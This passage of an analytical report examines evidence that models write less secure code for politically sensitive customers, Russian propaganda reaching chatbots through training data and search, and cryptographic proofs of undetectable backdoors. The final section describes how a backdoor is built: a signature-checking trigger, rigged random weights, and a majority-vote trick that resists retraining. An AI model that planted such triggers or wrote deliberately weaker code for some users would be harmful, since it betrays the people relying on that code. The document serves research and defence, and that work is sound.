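In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Three companies have instead looked for suspicious behaviour in models that Chinese developers released publicly. They give a model the same coding task many times and change only the stated customer, for example by naming no customer in some requests and a US government agency in others. The customer is irrelevant to the task, so the share of unsafe programs should stay about the same. If it rises for certain customers, their names work like a trigger, whether or not anyone intended it.

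### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The earliest of these tests, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), examined DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, ran its own copy of the model, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

The team wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt. One version named no customer, and the others named a company, a type of organisation, a place, a political group or a combination of these, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The team sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts to each model five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model and 250 for each version of the system prompt. A second model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

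DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added wording. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

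The Tibet example changes two things at once, because the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. A fairer comparison would be with a prompt for an industrial control system in the US or in no particular place. CrowdStrike lists the wordings for such prompts but doesn't give their rates.

The result could also be partly chance. If the answers are independent, two groups of 250 with the same true rate would differ by 8.2 points or more about 3% of the time. That would be fair evidence from one planned comparison, but 120 wordings can each be compared with the baseline. If none of them had an effect and the true rate was always 19%, the highest of the 120 measured rates would typically be about 25%. The rates may vary less by chance than this, since CrowdStrike used the same 50 tasks with every wording. The company says several wordings differed significantly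 from the baseline, but it doesn't say how many or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The wordings it names all concern subjects sensitive in China, but so do about 60% of those it tested, so this is only weak evidence against chance.

To check the judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Errors that are equally common for every customer can't create a gap, but they do shrink a real one. If the judge recognises 91% of unsafe programs and 91% of safe ones, a true gap of *d* appears as *d* × (0.91 + 0.91 − 1), or 0.82*d*, so an observed gap of 8.2 points would mean a true gap of 10. Errors that depend on the customer are more worrying. A program for a Uyghur group may name the group in its page titles or comments, and the judge might be more likely to mark that program as vulnerable. A sample of 85 answers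 is far too small to check this across 121 wordings.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 several times for a complete website for a Uyghur group. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. In the published example, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. CrowdStrike says websites for a football fan club had milder flaws, but gives no rates for those websites.

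At least one group tried several ways to repeat the main finding and failed, according to an online forum post by gersonkroiz. The group cautions that CrowdStrike had left out many details of the design, and that its own members' lack of a security background may have made their instructions to the judge worse. The failure therefore weakens the finding but does not refute it.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

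*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the US government contractor Booz Allen, covers newer models. The company tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in May 2026 and released the results on 5 June. The models wrote new programs, added features to existing ones and looked for ten planted flaws in a codebase. Booz Allen used 27 versions of the system prompt, some of which named neutral customers such as a local restaurant.

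The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 130% higher when the customer was a US federal agency than when no particular customer was named. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, and the score of the fourth, Kimi K2.5, did not change. Claude's score fell by 18%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they describe changes in a score, not the share of programs that were unsafe. The samples were also small. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but the company says it scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings, that is seven or eight programs per combination, though the team repeated key tests up to 15 times. The company gives no confidence intervals or significance tests, so the increases of 5% and 20% could easily be noise. The 130% increase is less likely to be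 noise, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much less likely.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. If a model refuses the easier tasks for one customer but not for another, the programs left to score cover different sets of tasks. CrowdStrike's test has the same problem with Falun Gong, for which DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code 45% of the time.

Booz Allen separately tested when models refuse requests. It asked them for government tools in two versions, such as a detector for Chinese hackers and one for Russian hackers. It reports that every Chinese model always refused the Chinese version and always accepted the Russian one, although its chart shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80%. Even a less uniform pattern would show that political training affects how models respond to coding requests. Unlike a hidden flaw, though, a refusal is visible to the user,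 who can go to another model.

Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends banning these models from US government systems and critical infrastructure. Insecure code might justify a ban whatever its cause, but that argument would apply equally to an American model with the same flaws. The company also promotes its own platform for testing models, so it stands to gain if customers take the findings seriously.

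### Hirundo's test and its remedy

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test with a much better measure of security. Luria's company, Hirundo, asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build a web service where users sign up, log in and store a secret. A public benchmark called BaxBench ran each service and attacked it with ready-made exploits, rather than having a judge score the code, so every flaw it counted was one that an attacker could use.

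Hirundo collected 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones. It then altered the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the test. The rates in the table come from *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study.

| Customers compared | What was counted | Original model | Altered model |
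|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | Apps that an attack broke into | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral | Apps where any user could read others' secrets | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| US defence contractor and neutral, with an instruction to write secure code | Apps that an attack broke into | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

Luria reports the three gaps in the original model as relative increases of 19%, 28% and 27%. Rough calculations from the rates give each a p-value of 0.02 to 0.03, meaning a gap that large would appear 2% to 3% of the time if the customer made no difference. However, each gap comes from a different combination of customers, measure and instructions, and with so many combinations available, a few would probably reach this level by chance. All the apps were also written for the same task, so the result may not extend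 to other kinds of software.

Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that the gaps matter less to a buyer than the overall failure rates. More than half of the apps failed even for the Chinese contractor, so this model's code needs other checks before anyone uses it.

The altered model is the most informative part of the study because, if removing political training also removes the security gap, the training probably caused it. Hirundo says it used no coding tasks or customer descriptions when changing the weights. In the company's own test of 500 politically sensitive questions, the share of censored or pro-government answers fell from 46.6% to 4%.

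The results only partly support this. The gap between the two defence contractors shrank from 11 points to 1, but the samples are small and the p-value for that change is about 0.15. The change for the Hong Kong group is stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.02. The alteration also lowered the leak rate in apps for neutral customers from 37% to 30%, so it may have changed how the model codes in general. Hirundo could have tested this by altering a second copy of the model by a similar amount to remove something unrelated to politics.

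Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so it has a direct interest in reporting both a problem and a successful fix. But it published the altered model, so others can repeat the comparison. Reports differ on whether anyone has. Antipov writes that an independent check cast doubt on the original conclusions, while *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no third-party replication by 1 November.

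Luria also overstates the evidence by calling the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", a conclusion that neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen reached. Luria says Hirundo was the first to show that the behaviour is in the weights, but CrowdStrike had already produced much the same evidence by running DeepSeek-R1 without outside filters. Finding a behaviour in the weights also does not explain how it got there.

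Security scanners can miss flaws that nobody has hidden. Hirundo also ran a common scanner on 1,840 apps, and it flagged two, although BaxBench's attacks had succeeded against 1,144. The main flaw was an ordinary mistake, a missing check that a secret belonged to the user requesting it. Booz Allen calls the flaws it found "highly obfuscated" because standard scanners missed them, but that doesn't show that anyone hid them.

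### Larger studies of industry and country

In July 2026, *SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) examined whether harmless changes in context also affect the code that models write. It compared neutral requests with requests set in eight industries, including defence, government and nuclear power. The study ran 5,355 tests on seven models, one of which returned no code. Two scanners checked the code from the other six.

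The scanners flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from industry prompts. The difference is not significant (p = 0.24), and sabotage would be expected to raise the industry rate. None of the eight industries differed significantly from the neutral prompts. For all industries together, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a large general increase is unlikely.

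The test was much weaker for any one industry. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran calculate that, with only 235 neutral programs, they could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. They could therefore have missed an effect as large as the 8.2 points in CrowdStrike's example. The evidence is weaker still for a single model. Qwen3 32B, for example, produced flaws in 11% of its neutral programs and 13% of its programs for government, a difference of one program out of 45.

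The choice of tasks limited the test further. Of the nine tasks, one produced flagged code every time under neutral prompts, so its rate could not rise. Another six never produced flagged code. The two researchers read 90 programs from those six tasks and found 24 with flaws that both scanners had missed. The combined rates are therefore a poor measure of changes in most kinds of flaw.

*SECDRIFT* also shows how easily a comparison can change more than the customer. The industry prompts left out a worked example that the neutral prompts included, and some asked for a slightly different function. In a cleaner version, the researchers kept the request the same and swapped only the terminology. The rate then fell by 0.8 points, well within chance (p = 0.76). The study doesn't contradict the three company tests, because it varied the industry and never mentioned a country or a political cause.

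In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), a team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory, analysed 30.73 million Python programs from seven models. They told each model to take on a gender, an occupation or one of 112 nationalities, then gave it standard programming problems. They measured whether the programs passed their tests and how closely they resembled a reference solution.

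Some countries will score higher than others by chance, so the team estimated how much spread chance alone would produce. They averaged each country's results, after adjusting for task difficulty, and took the standard deviation of those averages, *s*<sub>obs</sub>. Then they shuffled the country labels among the programs for each task 1,000 times and recalculated the spread, *s*<sub>null</sub>. A ratio *s*<sub>obs</sub> / *s*<sub>null</sub> close to 1 means that the results vary between countries about as much as they would if the labels were random.

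Before this adjustment, country seemed to matter most, with the largest spread in 12 of 14 combinations of model and problem set. After the adjustment, the median ratio for country was 1.00. Occupation had a ratio of 1.29, but the effect was tiny and was much more on the form of the code than on whether it worked. The occupations with unusual results also varied from model to model.

The Los Alamos result is a reason for caution about method, but it doesn't show whether the Chinese models are biased. Eren and colleagues did not measure security or test any Chinese models, and the country described the model's assumed identity instead of its customer. Their test also checks for a general spread across 112 countries, so it could miss a strong effect for only two or three of them. But CrowdStrike could apply the same shuffling to its 30,250 answers, without running the model again, to test whether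 the 70 or so politically sensitive wordings stand out from the other 50.

### Why the code might get worse

Judge error can't explain all of the findings, because Hirundo used working attacks. Chance is harder to rule out, because no company has published a result that would clearly survive correction for all the comparisons it could have made. Still, three companies using different methods found a change in the same direction, two of them in versions of Qwen3-Coder. This agreement is some evidence against chance, but weaker than three independent tests would provide, since Booz Allen and Hirundo knew the earlier results and companies have little reason to publicise a test that finds nothing.

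A real difference could still have a non-political cause. A request from a defence contractor might lead a model to write longer programs with more places for mistakes, or to imitate old government software. Claude's code improved by 18% when the customer was a US agency, which suggests that a customer's name can affect code even from a model not accused of favouring Beijing. Hirundo's comparison of US and Chinese contractors partly addresses this problem because both customers are in the same business.

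CrowdStrike favors the explanation that the insecure code is a side effect of political training, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write such code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may teach a model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things. Under this explanation, the negative association would also lead the model to write careless code. The company compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

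This explanation fits the refusals, the political pattern in CrowdStrike's results and the effect of Hirundo's alteration. It fits the result for the US defence contractor less well, since American customers are not a forbidden subject. Developers who avoid Chinese models may not avoid the behaviour, because a model with an American base can apparently acquire it from a Chinese model's output. CrowdStrike found the same behaviour, often more extreme, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

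Deliberate sabotage would look different if the saboteur wanted it to work reliably. Mada's planted line appeared in every piece of Linux kernel code and nowhere else, whereas the Tibet wording raised the share of unsafe programs from 19% to about 27%. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the flawed code was not valid PHP, the language requested, so it would have failed before anyone could exploit it. The model also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, which left fewer chances to get bad code into the group's software.

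None of this rules out intent. An attacker might prefer a small effect because it is deniable and harder to notice. A weak deliberate backdoor and an accidental association could produce the same code, so more tests of the same kind could confirm an effect and measure it precisely without helping to show which one caused it.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would use a short list of customers chosen in advance. Each sensitive customer would have a close match, such as democracy groups in Hong Kong and Brazil, or defence contractors in the US, China and India. It would test several paraphrases of each customer's description on the same large set of tasks. Researchers would attack the finished programs instead of asking a model to judge them, and would count refusals separately.

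The samples would have to be larger than CrowdStrike's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% in one planned comparison, researchers need about 410 answers per customer. If they correct for 120 comparisons, they need about 1,000.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | The gap disappears when the judge can't tell who the customer is | Remove customer names from the code, or use working attacks |
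| Chance | The gap disappears in a new sample | Repeat the test with customers chosen in advance, and shuffle the labels |
| Ordinary effects of wording | Matched customers in other countries show the same gap, as do non-Chinese models | Compare matched customers across many models |
| Side effect of political training | Political training creates the gap even when it includes no code | Give a clean model only the political training, then test its code |
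| Intent | Someone chose the behaviour | Examine training data, instructions to staff and internal records |

The test for political training would be the most useful addition because it reverses Hirundo's experiment. Researchers would take a model with no gap, train one copy on politically slanted answers and another on unrelated answers, and compare their code. If only the first copy wrote worse programs for the Hong Kong group, a developer could have caused the effect without meaning to.

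Such a result would make an accident plausible but would not prove that one had happened at Alibaba or DeepSeek. Evidence of intent has to come from how the developers trained their models. Strong evidence would be training data with examples of insecure code written only for certain customers, especially alongside instructions to create those examples. The released weights do not show any of this, so outside testers can measure the risk to a customer much more easily than they can assign blame for it.

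## Propaganda placed on the web and what public chatbots repeat

Someone with no access to a model can still try to influence its answers by publishing text on the web for it to learn from or look up. The Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that spread pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, is the best-documented candidate for doing this to public chatbots on a large scale. The network is separate from the news site Pravda.ru.

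### What the Pravda network publishes

The Pravda network copies posts in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, and publishes no original content. VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counts 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and 28 October 2026, with about 18,000 new articles a day in the last month. The data come from CheckFirst, a Finnish company that sells access to the full archive.

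News reports often say that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That figure seems too high. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, calculated it as a yearly rate from a sample, but CheckFirst's totals leave only about 3 million articles for the whole period before 2025. The network has since grown, publishing 6.8 million articles in 2025.

Much of this material is slanted or trivial rather than false. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, identified 207 provably false claims on the network's sites in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), though each claim can appear in many articles and languages.

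### Whether AI systems are the intended audience

Few people read the sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard, compared with about 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project found that Telegram channels linked to the network averaged 43 followers. The project concluded that the network was probably meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat it.

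The sites are also easy for machines to read. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes how the sites give web crawlers a full directory of their pages. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

All of this evidence is circumstantial. A directory of pages also helps ordinary search engines, and a site can have few readers because it failed to attract them. Dougan has fake news sites of his own, and NewsGuard doesn't name him as one of the network's operators. Propagandists also have a motive to exaggerate their influence. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often do so to justify their budgets.

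### Learned in training or found by search

A chatbot can repeat one of the network's stories because the model learned it in training or because the chatbot found it in a web search while answering. The model itself is poisoned only in the first case, and only if someone placed the text to influence the model.

The subject of a question can act as a trigger, even though neither case involves a backdoor with a hidden rule or secret phrase. A chatbot may be accurate about the war in Ukraine in general but repeat a planted story when asked about a village that only Russian outlets have mentioned. Lawfare describes how fringe sites repeat a story's specific terms until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it. As with a topic trigger in a backdoored model, the attacker can't choose who gets the false answer, and a fact-checker can find it by asking the same question.

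Audits of public chatbots mostly detect the second mechanism. When a chatbot links to a Pravda page, it evidently found the page by searching. A false answer with no link could come from either mechanism, or from the model repeating a false assumption in the question. Dates can help identify the source. NewsGuard's March 2025 audit included a staged video from the previous month, showing Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. Some chatbots cited Pravda articles about the video, which was too recent for the models to have learned about in training. To separate the mechanisms properly, an auditor would ask the same questions with search on and off, using models trained before and after the false claim appeared.

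### What the audits found

For that audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 15 false claims from the network. It asked about each claim neutrally, then as though it were true, and then as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33% of 450 answers, refuted it in 48% and did neither in 18%. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim did not link to them. The 33% therefore measures how often chatbots repeat claims that the network has spread, though the claims may have come from other sources.

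Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok about six weeks later and found far fewer false answers. They entered 13 English prompts in the UK and Switzerland, four times per chatbot in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to the network. Only four answers used such a link to support a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, which must have cited the network in roughly 30% of its answers.

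The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, examined the sources chatbots cite rather than the false claims they repeat. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state, with little difference between languages. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network. The larger problem was outlets such as RT and Sputnik, which don't need to manipulate anything to appear in search results.

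Four audits from 2026 cover newer chatbots:

- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims from the news, not all of them Russian.
- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test run with NewsGuard in July. Six chatbots with web access answered 30 English questions about 15 false claims spread by Russia, China or Iran.
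- The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to a July news summary by InternetUA.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover.

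| Audit | Answers | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | Repeating a false claim, even with a caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Not given | Repeating a false claim | Over 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 180 | Failing to debunk a false claim fully | About 25% |
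| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Supporting or amplifying a false claim | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 per model | Presenting a false or contested claim as true | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

These tests have covered elections only through individual claims. NewsGuard (2025) included Moldova's upcoming elections among the subjects of its June 2025 test, in which chatbots failed 40% of the time. In August, according to The Decoder, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a claim from a Russian influence operation. One or two claims are too few to estimate how chatbots perform on elections.

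### Why the rates differ

Part of the difference is in the definitions. GDI found that both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, including answers that attributed it to Russia and warned that it was unconfirmed. The share that presented it as true was much lower. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim with only a general caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it.

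The wording of a question also strongly affects the answer. In *Talking points*, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state sources, compared with 18% for slanted questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in multiple-choice tests on the day's BBC news. Models that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly got 19% to 70% right when the question contained a subtle false premise.

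One pair of questions may show this effect. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of ten chatbots repeated the false story that the Ukrainian president had blocked Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and their list of prompts that drew Pravda links, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows no such links for that question. The different wording may explain this, but so may NewsGuard's widely reported audit, which had meanwhile put a correction of the story on the web.

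An auditor can also raise or lower the rate by choosing which claims to test. Alyukov and colleagues used 13 prompts. Three concerned widely debunked claims, and none of the 96 answers to those linked to the Pravda network. Five came from NewsGuard, and 14 of 160 answers (9%) linked to it. The other five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and 20 of 160 answers (12.5%) linked to it. GDI tested only obscure subjects, and neither approach is wrong.

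Changes in the chatbots complicate comparisons over time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, chatbots gained web search, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose from 26% to 35%, so about half of the overall increase came from chatbots attempting questions they would once have avoided. NewsGuard also uses about ten new claims each time, so a few difficult ones can move the result by several points.

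The auditors chose questions about known falsehoods, which most people never ask about, so these rates don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to see propaganda. It is more useful to compare chatbots with what the same person would find without one, and only NPR among these auditors reported that comparison. The chatbots failed to challenge a false claim less often than search engines did. NPR counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the claim. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary results.

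### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the Pravda network because of data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. They reason that if grooming had worked, its links would appear in answers to many kinds of questions. The links appeared only for narrow claims, where a chatbot searching the web finds little else. They add that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies everything.

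The two explanations can both be true. The Pravda network publishes the pages, and data voids lead searches to return them. A network that posts 18,000 articles a day doesn't need to know where the voids are, because some of its articles will happen to fill them. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, also concludes that the findings of Alyukov and colleagues are compatible with NewsGuard's. The dispute is mostly about intent, which researchers can't determine from chatbot answers.

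The argument also covers only search. Links in answers don't show whether a model absorbed the network's claims in training, so their rarity doesn't rule out that kind of grooming.

### The network's text in training data

DFRLab searched the Common Crawl web archive for the Pravda network's English-language pages and found about 40,000 by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A single crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

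DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and cites the 250-document study. But that study used a planted trigger phrase, whereas a false claim about Ukraine has to compete with everything else about the war in the training data. Developers also filter the archive before training on it, so some of the pages may never reach a model.

To test whether a model had learned particular articles, DFRLab gave an article's opening sentence to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model without web search, and had it continue the text. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. It could not show whether models had learned articles from the Pravda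 network, because Llama's training data end in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports much larger numbers, including nearly 2 million documents from "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl for 2024. These numbers don't reliably measure the network. The counts begin in 2013, nine years before the network launched, and two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak, which are also the languages of unrelated newspapers called Pravda. Brandizzi judged only 2.68% of the documents to be hardcore propaganda.

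There is better evidence that state media can influence models through training, but it comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matched 3.1 million documents in an open training set to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the set's Chinese-language documents, and up to 24% of those mentioning certain political leaders or institutions. Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from this material, which suggests that they had trained on it.

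The team then gave Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter open model, extra pretraining on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect, so the scripting accounts for only part of the change. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The language of the question works like a trigger, though Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional.

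A similar effect is plausible wherever one government supplies much of the text in a language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media make up 0.19% of English pages in a recent crawl, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in a multilingual training set. Government-controlled outlets' share of the English state media reached 93% in 2025, largely because independent broadcasters had blocked web crawlers. The Pravda network publishes in several small languages, where its articles compete with less other text.

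A model's national origin is a poor predictor of how well it resists disinformation. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian and for Russian. When they questioned the models in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model most.

### Filtering and correcting

Filtering the training data is cheaper than retraining a model that has learned a falsehood. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned domains, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. Excluding domains is not enough on its own, because other sites copy their text. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site.

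Blocking sites in search takes effect immediately and without retraining, but it has the same weakness. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 compared with 13), although the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to read 2,183 search results in nine languages. They found that a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carry it too. In one case from *Talking points*, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted.

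Reliable reporting can fill a data void. Until it appears, a chatbot can still name the source of a claim and say that nobody else has confirmed it. GDI asked chatbots whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, and its replies ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

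## Proofs and trials on finding and removing hidden triggers

If few poisoned models are known, either few exist or people rarely find them. Which is more likely depends on how well people can detect backdoors. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find, though their proofs apply to attackers who build the model themselves. Researchers have had more success finding simpler backdoors that they planted through training.

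### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly charge applicants to change a few trivial details of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model would approve their loans.

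The backdoor uses a digital signature, the method that lets a computer check that a software update comes from its real publisher. The publisher signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, it is practically impossible to produce a valid signature for a new message. The company builds the backdoor as follows:

1. It trains an ordinary model *h* and generates a pair of keys.
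2. It divides every input into the main content *w*, a single bit *y*, and a string *σ* of *n* bits in places where small changes don't matter.
3. It adds a routine that uses the public key to check whether *σ* is a valid signature of *w* and *y*. If it is, the model gives the answer that *y* specifies. Otherwise, the model gives the same answer as *h*.
4. To trigger the backdoor, the company sets *y* to the answer it wants, signs *w* and *y* with the secret key, and puts the signature in *σ*. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits of the input.

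The altered model can differ from *h* only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester who had a practical way to find such an input by querying the model, without the secret key, could forge a signature, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can. The bank can therefore run as many tests as is practical and will get the same answers as from a clean model.

The bank also couldn't find a triggering input by reading the model's code, because the code contains only the public key. Seeing other applicants' triggered forms wouldn't help, since each signature is valid for only one message. However, the bank might notice the signature-checking routine in the code and conclude that the model has a backdoor.

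The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The proof also requires that the tester have limited computing power and that the input have room for a signature. A short loan form might not have enough room, but an image or a long document would.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any neural network resist further training. The attacker combines three copies of the network and uses the majority vote of their outputs. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the result of the vote stays the same. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the output, so it leaves these weights unchanged.

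### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The same paper has a stronger result for a simple type of network. The backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random. Training only determines how to combine the hidden units' outputs. For an input *x*, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)), where *g* is a random vector and *b* a random number.

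The attacker picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *g* from a rigged distribution, so that *g*·*s* is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

cos(2π(*g*·(*x* + *s*) + *b*)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

Every hidden unit changes sign, so the final classification flips. The attacker can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random number generator.

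No efficient test can tell the rigged vectors from ordinary ones unless it can also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is added can subtract one from the other to get *s*.

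These networks are far simpler than a language model. According to Khilar's review of later work, other researchers have extended undetectability to image models and to a class of deep networks. For the deep networks, even unlimited computing power would not help the inspector.

### Why poisoned data can't hide a signature

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot plant a rule as hard to reconstruct as a signature check. If a model learns a rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker's own training will fail to plant it.

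Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the secret made the rule equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

The result covers people who post text on the web or supply labelled training data, but not those who edit weights directly. It is also of limited use to defenders, because they need examples of triggered inputs. If the trigger is a random password, for example, it is easy to learn from inputs that contain it but almost impossible to guess without them. Kaneko acknowledges that the proof concerns reconstructing a trigger rule and does not show how to detect that a model has one.

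### Microsoft's scanner
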